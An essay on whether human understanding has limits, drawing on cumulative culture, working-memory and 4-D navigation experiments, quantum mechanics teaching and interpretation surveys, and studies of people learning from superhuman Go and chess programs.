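People achieve far more by learning from each other than by relying on their own understanding. Other animals have traditions too, but *The transition from animal to human culture*, a simulation study, notes that these generally don't improve or become more complex. Human culture is cumulative, meaning that each generation adds to what earlier ones left. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls this the "ratchet effect". It produces skills that no individual could have invented alone.

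*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites an example from the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Richard McElreath. Robert Burke set out to cross the Australian desert in 1860 and died on the journey, despite his advanced equipment and long exposure to the local environment. Aboriginal people had lived in the region for thousands of years. The two groups differed in what they had inherited from their ancestors, and Burke couldn't make up for that with his own ingenuity in the time he had.

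But a culture can improve a technique without anyone understanding why it works, as long as people copy the most successful versions. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which chains of people passed on designs for objects such as paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Suppose ten people copy the same paper aeroplane, and their small mistakes randomly change how far each copy flies, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. On average, the best of the ten will fly about 31 centimetres farther than the original. If the next ten people copy that one, and so on for ten rounds, the final plane will fly about three metres farther than the first, even if nobody knows anything about aerodynamics.

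This is compatible with Deutsch's claim that people can't imitate new and complex behaviour unless they understand what its parts are for, because knowing what a step is for isn't the same as knowing why it works. Someone may know that soaking a root makes it safe to eat without knowing what the water removes. That person can use the technique and check it by seeing whether anyone gets ill, but can't fully explain it. So the success of human culture is strong evidence against a nearby limit on what people can do, but weaker evidence against one on what they can understand.

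Copying the best paper aeroplane also stops helping once the design is about as good as folded paper allows. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes between improving techniques that use familiar natural phenomena and finding new phenomena to use, and argues that human culture is open-ended mainly because people keep finding new ones. Centuries of work on better sails would never have produced a steam engine, which uses the pressure of steam instead of the wind. This gives Deutsch some support, because a theory can lead people to look for a phenomenon they would be unlikely to find by copying one another.

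The fact that progress has been open-ended so far doesn't guarantee that it will continue. Deutsch himself thinks early humans were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years, but almost nothing changed because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

### The growing cost of catching up

Every discovery gives the next generation more to learn. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, a modelling study, examines this growing burden of learning as a limit on how far culture can accumulate.

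A simple calculation shows how it could slow research down. Suppose people have 60 years for study and research combined, and need 20 years of study to reach the frontier of a subject. That leaves 40 years for research. Suppose also that each year of research by one generation adds 0.05 years, or about 18 days, to what the next generation has to learn. The second generation then needs 22 years of study and has 38 left. After n generations, the time left for research is

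40 × 0.95ⁿ years.

This comes to about 24 years after ten generations and three years after fifty. Research keeps slowing but never stops completely. *Peak Intelligence* (2019), a blog post, predicts much the same for science, but adds that we can't tell how far this has already gone.

The calculation leaves out the main reason for optimism, which is that good explanations make old knowledge easier to learn. Newton's laws cover both falling apples and orbiting planets, so students don't need separate rules for each. If a new theory halved the study time after ten generations, from 36 years to 18, researchers would have 42 years left, more than the first generation had. In this model, understanding can keep growing only if people simplify what they know as fast as they add to it. An AI that produced discoveries quickly but explained them badly would make that harder.

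Patel suggested to Deutsch that research has become less productive over the past 50 years because people have already made the easy discoveries. Deutsch blamed academic culture. He thinks physicists could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s if theoretical physics hadn't become so rigid. Both explanations could be partly right, but they predict different things. If academic culture is the main cause, research should have slowed less outside universities, and reforms should speed it up again. If the cause is the amount there is to learn, researchers should need longer training and larger teams even in well-run laboratories.

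### Can a community understand what no member does?

People can also specialise to reduce the time each of them spends learning. If a subject takes 40 years to learn, two people can learn half each in 20. But then neither knows the whole subject, and it isn't obvious that the pair understands it.

The classification of the finite simple groups is a well-known case in mathematics. A group is a collection of operations that people can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. Under the classification, each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about a hundred mathematicians.

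Someone reading five pages a day could finish this 10,000-page proof in five and a half years, unlike the 200-terabyte one. Learning enough of each specialty to judge its pages is harder. Most mathematicians who use the theorem have never tried, and rely on the experts for each part. Those experts were wrong once, in the early 1980s, when they announced that the proof was complete. One large part was unfinished, and mathematicians didn't fill the gap until 2004.

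If the members of a community can use a theorem and explain each part of its proof to anyone willing to put in the work, the community in a sense understands the proof, provided that the parts fit together. That can be hard to guarantee, because a community can have all the facts it needs and still miss the conclusion. Suppose one biologist knows that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, and another knows that blocking the enzyme would cure a disease. Until somebody puts the two facts together, nobody knows that the drug is a cure. This is more a practical limit than a permanent one, because one person who read both biologists' papers could make the connection.

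### Does AI help build understanding or replace it?

AI could help by finding such connections and teaching people the background they lack. But a good answer from an AI doesn't always give its user much understanding. Deutsch told TNO that a program could explain a cancer diagnosis by showing which X-ray it used and what it detected there. A doctor could use that explanation to check the diagnosis but wouldn't learn from it how the disease develops.

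To find out whether people have learned anything from an AI, researchers have to test them afterwards without it, preferably on new problems. A student who finishes twice as many exercises with a chatbot may have learned twice as much, or may have copied the answers and learned nothing, and the practice scores would be the same in both cases.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested their elite debaters this way after AI coaching, which brought little or no improvement. But this is weak evidence about understanding, because the debaters may have understood what the AI was doing but been unable to type fast enough to match it.

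## What do experiments and quantum mechanics show about the limits of human thought?

McGinn and Deutsch argue about the limits of human thought mostly from principle, but psychologists have measured some of these limits. The best known is the size of working memory. George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as seven unrelated digits. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, Nelson Cowan later proposed a limit of about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that someone can remember as one unit because the group already means something to them. Few people could repeat 911007101123 after hearing it once, but 911, 007, 101 and 123 is much easier for someone who recognizes 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond.

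The limit depends on what people are remembering. They can recall about eight digits or six words, four or five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that Cowan's figure of four, give or take one, applies when long-term memory and grouping help as little as possible. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented participants from silently rehearsing a list. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit and how to measure it, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

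Chunks can also contain other chunks. In writing, for example, strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and words make up phrases and paragraphs (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011, *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*). If someone has four chunks in mind, each made of four smaller chunks of four items, they have 64 items within reach. So the limit is on how many chunks a person can handle at once, and each chunk can contain a great deal.

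### What happens with five variables

Working out how several things affect each other is harder than remembering them. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested this with statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on others. If people prefer hot drinks in winter and cold drinks in summer, there is a two-way interaction between drink and season. The interaction is three-way if the season matters more to people who work outdoors, four-way if this effect of working outdoors is larger for old people than for young people, and five-way if that gap between old and young is wider in cities than in villages.

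Halford and colleagues showed 30 academics bar graphs of an interaction and asked them to complete a description so that it matched the graphs. They chose this task because it is hard to split into smaller parts. People became slower and less accurate from three-way to four-way interactions, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. In a press release from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford recalled a typical comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

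The study was small, and the harder problems also had more bars to read. If each variable has two values, a four-way interaction has 16 bars and a five-way interaction has 32. Some errors may therefore have come from trouble reading the graphs. But the participants were academics, who probably don't struggle with bar charts, and a drop to chance is a large effect.

Anyone can calculate a five-way interaction with a pencil. Suppose people rate a hot drink 8 in winter and 3 in summer, and a cold drink 4 in winter and 9 in summer. The hot drink is 4 points ahead in winter and 6 behind in summer, so the two-way interaction is 4 − (−6) = 10. A five-way interaction involves 32 ratings. Subtracting them in pairs gives 16 differences, and repeating the process gives eight, then four, two and one. This takes 31 subtractions, none harder than the first. Someone can get the right number and check it,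 but may still have no intuitive sense of what it means about people and their drinks.

Concepts can also reduce the load. Someone who thinks of speed as a single quantity doesn't have to keep track of distance and time separately. But a trip at 60 kilometres an hour could take one hour or three, so someone who thinks only about speed will miss any pattern that depends on time alone. People can therefore think about relations among far more than four variables if they have the right concepts, but somebody has to find those concepts first.

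### Learning to navigate in four dimensions

Nobody has ever moved through a space with four dimensions, but distances in one are easy to calculate. If you go 5 metres forward, 3 metres to the right and 4 metres up, you will be √(5² + 3² + 4²), or about 7.1 metres, from where you started. A fourth dimension adds one more direction at right angles to the others. If you then go 6 metres that way, your distance from the start will be √(5² + 3² + 4² + 6²), or about 9.3 metres.

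Chollet, however, listed four-dimensional navigation among the tasks that people do badly. Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, tested whether practice helps. Five adults played a computer game at home in which they moved along corridors in a four-dimensional maze. The screen showed the corridor in perspective, with red and blue tints to help players see the two new directions, called "hot" and "cold". Each corridor had four straight segments and three bends, one left or right, one up or down, and one hot or cold. At the end, players had to turn to face the start, which was out of sight, and the game then displayed their error in degrees. Pointing at random gives an average error of 90 degrees.

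Whenever players went round a bend, they had to rotate, and a corridor that had been behind them could end up on their cold side. They therefore couldn't treat "hot" as just a label on a three-dimensional maze.

Someone who could think only in three dimensions could still beat chance by ignoring the first segment and pointing to where the second one began. If all the segments were the same length, the error would be 30 degrees, because its tangent would be 1/√3. In a simulation using the actual mazes' segment lengths, a player who did this perfectly had an average error of 28 degrees. So a player needed an average error clearly below 28 degrees to show any grasp of the fourth dimension.

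| Player | Minutes spent in 4-D mazes | Average error, first ten mazes | Average error, last ten mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° |
| 2 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° |
| 3 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° |
| 4 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° |
| 5 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° |

Four of the five players did it, after 1.5 to 5.5 hours of practice. Their progress was uneven. The first player was stuck at around 46 degrees for more than a hundred mazes and then improved sharply. The fifth stopped playing before showing any sign of four-dimensional ability, and Aflalo and Graziano couldn't tell whether the player needed more time or would never have managed it.

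It is less clear whether the successful players had an intuition for the space. They rarely saw the same maze twice, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. But Aflalo and Graziano didn't know what strategies the players used. A player could have counted the cubes in each segment and kept a mental list of four lengths, updating it at every bend. That would be calculation, and we would expect someone who had just worked out the rule to improve suddenly.

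Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. People with basic knowledge of geometry viewed line segments in four-dimensional space through a virtual-reality display and judged their lengths and the angles between them. They had very little practice and no feedback, yet their judgments took account of the fourth dimension. Earlier work described on the Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D* page found that people easily learned to use landmarks in four-dimensional environments.

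A player who can face roughly the right way without calculating has a feel for four-dimensional space. This doesn't show that anyone could picture a four-dimensional object, but a feel for something doesn't require a picture of it, just as number sense doesn't. At least some of the intuitions people lack are probably ones they have never had a reason to practise.

A four-dimensional maze is a fairly easy test, because it follows the familiar rules of geometry with one direction added. Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, is a harder one because it conflicts with assumptions that people make without noticing.

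### A game with a 75 percent limit

The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, shows the conflict with very little mathematics. It is a version of a test that the physicist John Bell proposed in the 1960s. Two players, Alice and Bob, sit in separate rooms. They can agree on any plan beforehand but can't communicate once the game begins. In each round, a referee tosses a coin for each player to decide whether to ask them question 0 or question 1. Each player answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both got question 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

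If both players always answer 0, they win whenever at least one of them gets question 0, which is 75 percent of the time. No plan can do better. Call Alice's planned answers to the two questions A₀ and A₁, and Bob's B₀ and B₁. To win every time, they would need

A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀ and A₁ ≠ B₁.

If the first three conditions hold, all four answers are equal and the last condition fails. Every plan therefore loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases. Choosing answers by coin toss doesn't help, because that just picks a plan at random each round, and no plan wins more than 75 percent of rounds on average.

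Now suppose that for each round Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled photons, which are particles of light whose quantum states remain linked however far apart they are. Each player sends their photon towards a polarising filter, answers 1 if it gets through, and answers 0 if it doesn't. For a suitable pair, quantum mechanics predicts that the two results will match with probability

cos²(difference between the angles of the filters).

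Alice sets her filter to 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1. Bob uses 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1. In the three cases where their answers need to match, their filters are 22.5° apart, so the answers match with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854. When both get question 1, their filters are 67.5° apart, so their answers match with probability of about 0.146 and differ with probability of about 0.854. Alice and Bob therefore win about 85.4 percent of the time, whichever questions they get.

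A referee who knew no physics could easily detect this. Over 1,000 rounds, players without entangled photons would win at most 750 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. Players with ideal equipment would win about 854. Real equipment does somewhat worse, but Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that physicists have run Bell's test in many forms and that the results rule out the everyday picture.

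### The assumption that fails

The proof of the 75 percent limit treats A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ as four definite answers. This assumes realism, which means that Alice's photon has a definite result for each angle, including the one she doesn't choose. It also assumes locality, which means that her result doesn't depend on which question Bob gets in the other room. Each assumption seems obvious, but photons that win 85.4 percent of the time can't satisfy both.

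Suppose someone puts each glove of a pair in its own box and sends one box to Alice's room and the other to Bob's. When Alice opens hers and finds the left glove, she knows at once that Bob has the right one. This isn't mysterious, because each glove was left or right all along. The same explanation works for entangled photons when both filters are at the same angle, where the results always match. But gloves, or any other objects that carry their answers with them, can't win more than 75 percent of the time.

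Saying that the results are random until someone measures the photons isn't enough to explain the winning rate either. If chance operated separately in each room, the players could do just as well by tossing coins in advance and carrying a list of the results, which would let them win at most 75 percent of the time.

The proof also assumes that the referee's coin tosses have nothing to do with the photons, and that each measurement has only one result. Some physicists would rather give up one of these assumptions than realism or locality. The experiments show that at least one of the proof's assumptions is false, but not which one.

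Alice and Bob can't use the photons to send messages. Each photon has an even chance of getting through its filter at any angle, so Bob's results look like coin tosses whatever Alice does. They can't tell that they have been winning until someone compares their answers.

### What physicists agree and disagree about

Physicists understand quantum mechanics extremely well, if understanding a theory means being able to use and check it. Computer chips and medical scanners, for example, depend on quantum mechanics. Physicists can also explain the winning rate in one sense, because they can derive the cosine rule and the 85.4 percent from the theory.

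But they don't agree about what happens to the photons. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports a survey by the journal Nature, which emailed more than 15,000 researchers and invited people attending a conference for the centenary of quantum mechanics. More than 1,100 replied. The table shows the share who favoured each main interpretation and how each treats entangled particles.

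| Interpretation | Favoured by | What it implies for an entangled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | The particles have no definite properties until someone measures them |
| Epistemic | About 17% | The quantum state is only information, so the link between the particles need not be physical |
| Many worlds | 15% | Every combination of linked results happens, each in a different world |
| Bohmian | 7% | The particles have definite properties all along, but one can affect the other instantly |
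| Spontaneous collapse | About 4% | The shared state physically collapses, even if nobody measures it |

Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The rest considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Thirty-six percent said the wavefunction, the mathematical description of an object's quantum state, represents something real, while 47 percent said it is just a useful tool. Thirty-nine percent said measuring one entangled particle really has an instant effect on its distant partner.

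The survey also asked whether an electron passing through a screen with two slits goes through both if nobody checks which one it goes through. Thirty-one percent said yes, 14 percent said no, and 48 percent said the question was meaningless.

The survey is an imperfect guide to what physicists in general think, because fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people who care about the interpretation of the theory were probably more likely to reply. But those people should also have thought about it most, which makes their disagreement more striking. Only 20 percent of respondents who had done research on the foundations of physics or on philosophy chose the Copenhagen interpretation. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that physicists are divided at every career stage, so neither long experience nor recent training seems to settle the matter.

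Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers haven't thought about the question. Of those who favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 29 percent said the wavefunction was real and 63 percent said it was only information about probabilities. The physicist Renato Renner inferred from inconsistencies like this that many researchers use the theory without engaging deeply with what it means. That is reasonable when building a quantum computer, but it suggests that the survey measures a lack of interest in explanation as well as an inability to find one.

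### Is it hard because of how people teach it?

If quantum mechanics were beyond human understanding, better teaching shouldn't help much. *Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the difficulty comes from the mathematics usually used to teach it. The paper cites a survey of 58 American university courses on quantum information, more than 90 percent of which covered or reviewed complex numbers and several topics from matrix algebra. Schools tend to avoid this mathematics and teach the history and philosophy of the subject instead. The paper also cites research that found that formal teaching can make quantum physics incomprehensible to school students, while very informal teaching can leave them with serious misconceptions. The comparison with gloves could easily become one of these,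 because a student who only hears about filters at the same angle will never find out that the comparison is wrong.

Quantum Picturalism uses diagrams in place of the matrices that normally describe operations on qubits, the quantum version of bits. The matrix for an operation on n qubits is a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid of numbers, so it has 64 numbers for three qubits and more than a million for ten. In the diagrams, each qubit is a wire, and operations consist of coloured dots called spiders, which can have any number of legs. Connected spiders of the same colour merge. If two spiders of different colours share two legs, those legs disappear. A plain spider with only two legs left is a piece of wire.

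For example, an operation called CNOT flips the second bit if the first bit is 1. Doing it twice changes nothing, since the second flip undoes the first. To show this with matrices, a student has to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications. In the diagrams, a CNOT is a green spider on one wire joined to a red spider on the other. When one CNOT follows another, the two green spiders merge and so do the two red ones, which leaves one green and one red spider joined by two legs. Those legs disappear, leaving two plain wires.

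The diagrams are a form of chunking, because the student handles a few shapes instead of dozens of numbers. Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues (2025), in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics*, cite proofs that people can use the diagrams to derive any equation they can derive with the usual mathematics, so the method isn't a simplified substitute for the real theory.

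### The trial with school students

In 2023, the researchers taught the method to British volunteers aged 16 to 18. They received 734 applications and randomly selected 75 people from those who were fluent in English and could commit the time, while balancing the numbers of boys and girls. Some dropped out and were replaced, and 54 finished. About four in five participants said they had known little or nothing about quantum theory beforehand.

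The online course provided 16 hours of training over eight weeks, with a recorded lecture and a live tutorial each week. Students then had three weeks to complete an exam at home. Apart from one easy two-part question, the researchers adapted all the questions from Oxford postgraduate exams. For one of these, students had to show that a three-qubit circuit does nothing overall, which would require multiplying 8 × 8 grids of numbers in the usual mathematics.

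The researchers report that 82 percent passed and 48 percent got a distinction, a mark of 70 or above. These figures leave out everyone who failed the easy question, which mainly required students to reproduce two definitions from the course. The researchers wanted to exclude people who hadn't made an effort, but their rule would also exclude someone who had worked hard and understood nothing. Of all 54 students, 36 (67 percent) passed and 20 (37 percent) got a distinction. The average mark was 58, and the pass mark was 50.

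The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that diagrams work better than matrices. It also had no exam before the course, and no later one to test how much students remembered. Two of the method's developers, Bob Coecke and Aleks Kissinger, adapted the exam from one they had used at Oxford and marked it without seeing each other's marks. A third researcher marked the ten scripts on which they differed most. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company where several of the researchers worked, paid for the trial. The students were also motivated enough to volunteer for a quantum course during exam season.

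Dündar-Coecke and colleagues found no significant correlation between exam marks and school grades in mathematics, and suggest that the method may work for people without the usual aptitude for science. The result is weak evidence for this, because they had both figures for only 37 students. In a group that small, a correlation has to be above about 0.33 to be significant, and theirs was 0.27.

An earlier paper, *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021), refers back to a bolder claim that school students using diagrams could outperform their teachers using the standard mathematics. This trial did not test that claim. A good test of the method would randomly assign similar students to learn with diagrams or matrices, give both groups equal teaching time, and set them the same problems in a supervised exam.

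Still, a study doesn't need a control group to show that something is possible. If 20 teenagers can get distinctions on questions like these after 16 hours of training, matrices can't be essential to solving them. The main doubt is how much help the students had at home, since the exam wasn't supervised.

What the successful students understood is less clear. They could use the rules, check each step, and explain why one diagram equals another. But one student said the third exam question was about concepts "rather than the manipulation of the diagrams", and another wanted to know more about how the system connects to physics. The course also left out the Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change continuously over time.

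Better teaching can only remove the difficulties that come from the mathematics. A student who derives the CHSH result in three lines of diagrams gets the same 85.4 percent winning rate and still has to decide which assumption to give up. The physicists in Nature's survey understood the mathematics but disagreed about how to interpret quantum mechanics.

### Why this is weak evidence for closure

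Quantum mechanics is a poor example of a truth that is closed to human minds in McGinn's sense, because humans came up with it. Human brains evolved to deal with objects like rocks and animals, which never behave like entangled photons. Physicists developed the theory by following the mathematics and doing experiments, even where the results conflicted with their intuitions. So people can discover and test a theory without first finding it intuitive.

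The disagreement about what the theory means doesn't look much like closure either, because physicists have at least five explanations and a closed mind would have none. The main reason they can't choose is that the interpretations make broadly the same predictions. A superintelligence with the same experimental results might be just as unable to tell which was true. It might think of a decisive experiment, but so might a human. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents thought experiments would help to decide between the interpretations.

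Deutsch, who has developed the many-worlds interpretation, would say that it already gives people a good explanation of quantum mechanics. If he is right, most physicists reject an explanation they are able to understand, so their failing is not one of comprehension.

A defender of closure could reply that all the present interpretations are wrong and that humans can't conceive of the right one. This would explain why so few physicists are confident in the interpretation they prefer. Another possible explanation is that quantum mechanics may be hard for anyone to interpret because it is incomplete. It can't yet describe gravity, and three quarters of the respondents expect a more complete theory to replace it. The physicist Robert Spekkens expects people to recognise the correct interpretation once somebody finds it, because it will make more sense of things than any before it.

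Quantum mechanics isn't strong evidence against closure either, because any theory that really was closed to us would be missing from physics altogether.

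## Can people learn what superhuman AI systems have discovered?

Chess and Go are a more direct test of whether people could follow the discoveries of a much better mind, which quantum mechanics can't show because people worked it out for themselves. Machines have been far ahead of the best players in both games for years, and people who have learned from the machines should make better moves.

### What Go players learned from machines

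The average quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed from 1950 until 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and then rose sharply. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to score more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. If KataGo estimated a 52 percent chance of winning with its own choice and 49 percent with the player's move, the player's move lost 3 points and scored 97 out of 100.

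Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that created a sequence missing from all earlier games in their records. As the records grow, that move should come later, and it did until superhuman programs appeared. Then it started to come earlier. The gap in quality between these new moves and other moves also shrank. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, the new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before superhuman AI and 0.09 points lower afterwards.

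The other moves improved by 0.60 points each. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, or 30 per player. If the gains simply add up, they are worth about 18 points of winning chance against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Memorising the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement, but players also learned something they could apply to new positions. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

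The study doesn't show how much of this the players could explain. A player can pick up a feel for good shapes from thousands of games played by a program without knowing why the shapes are good. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether AI caused the change and whether the new moves led to the better play. AI is by far the most likely cause, given the timing, but the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison.

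### How to find a concept inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to identify chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people lacked, and then to teach those ideas to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that tries out possible continuations.

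Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The layer that Schut and colleagues relied on most has 16,384 of them. They treat a concept as a direction, which is another list of the same length. To find out how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

where v is the direction and z is the position. With only three numbers, the direction might be (1, 0, −2). A position with the numbers (3, 5, 1) then scores 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and one with (2, 9, 2) scores 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, so the first position shows more of the concept.

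To find unlabelled directions, the researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Such positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training. In each one, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with several lines it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the chosen line must instead score no higher than the rejected ones. Among the directions that fit, they preferred those with the most zero entries, to leave out anything irrelevant.

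This produces many candidates, some of which are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than a fifth of the positions that show the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

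The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the patterns the network showed on positions from AlphaZero's games, and then from those it showed on positions from human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 of every thousand candidates survived both filters.

Schut and colleagues also report a more general sign that AlphaZero's games contain something new. In the network layer they used, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5 percent more than the 7,857 spanned by positions from human games. I treat this as a hint at most. A direction isn't necessarily a concept, and because the researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, the count would miss any human idea that the network lacks.

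### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, their 2023 preprint, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the strongest players in the world. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations in those puzzles and tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

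| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

One of the concepts involves an opening position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king slightly exposed, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste a move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where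 it was. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four later ones.

Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces over material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero does to rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety. They also note that AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, with no reward for winning quickly. Humans get tired and can hope for an opponent's mistake, so AlphaZero's best plan may be a poor choice for them.

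The sample is very small. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed level on three. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would have been at least eight rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Given those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the possibility is not negligible.

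The study also had no comparison group. The first round may simply have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge, although players at this level do that anyway. A better test would give half the players the same amount of practice on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. Since the researchers kept only concepts that a program could learn quickly, the results provide little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's overall knowledge a person could learn.

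Even when the lessons succeeded, the grandmasters became better at using the concepts than at explaining them. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop move only loosely, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, and concede that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. The grandmasters may have developed an intuition for something that neither they nor their teachers could put into words.

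### When perfect play looks like nonsense

Machines play some chess endings perfectly, but experts can't see any plan in the moves. An endgame tablebase is a database that lists the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming that both sides play perfectly. With seven pieces, including the kings, there are about 424 trillion positions. In one of them, White needs 549 moves to force checkmate. People who have played through such games report that the pieces seem to wander around the board, and that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner.

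A much simpler game shows how programs build these tables. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing an empty pile has already lost. Piles of one, two or three are wins for the player to move, who can take everything. A pile of four is a loss, because every move leaves the opponent with a winning pile. Piles of five, six and seven are wins, because the player can leave four, and a pile of eight is a loss. Programs build chess tablebases in the same way, working backwards from checkmate.

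In the counter game, a rule explains the table. The losing piles are the multiples of four, because whatever one player takes, the other can take enough to bring the two turns' total to four. Someone who knows this rule doesn't need the table. Nobody has found a comparable rule for the longest chess endings.

Some chess endgame results might have no explanation that people can use. A compressed version of the seven-piece endgame tables takes up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position, so the results contain a great deal of regularity, but the file is still far too long for anyone to read. A much shorter description is a small program that contains the rules of chess and works backwards to produce the entire table. Anyone can understand that program, and it explains why every entry is correct, but it doesn't give players a plan because they can't run it during a game. A useful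 explanation would have to be both short and quick to apply, and there is no guarantee that every fact about chess has one.

The 549-move win may not follow any plan, in which case a superintelligence wouldn't find one either. It could play the ending perfectly by looking up each move, and people can do that too, so the win is a poor example of a thought too deep for humans. But people's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that there is none, and a mind with a larger working memory might see one that takes more pieces into account than we can.

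People have learned from shorter endings. Tablebases showed that two bishops generally beat a lone knight, in at most 78 moves, although analysts in 1851 believed the knight could hold out. The grandmaster John Nunn has written three books based on detailed analysis of tablebases. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how Peter Leko, who later challenged for the world championship, lay in bed as a boy thinking about one database ending. At breakfast he said he had found a winning strategy, and he then beat the computer without a mistake. People can therefore find an organising idea in an ending that had looked like a list of facts.

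### Detectors designed by a computer

Physicists have an advantage over the chess player facing a 549-move win, because they can examine a machine's discovery part by part. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn and colleagues (2023) used computers to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. An ordinary detector splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down long arms and compares them when they return. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly.

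A better design is valuable even if nobody knows why it works. The waves weaken in proportion to distance, so an instrument that can detect waves half as strong can reach twice as far and search eight times the volume of space. Physicists can also check a design before building it by calculating from known laws how much signal and noise it should produce.

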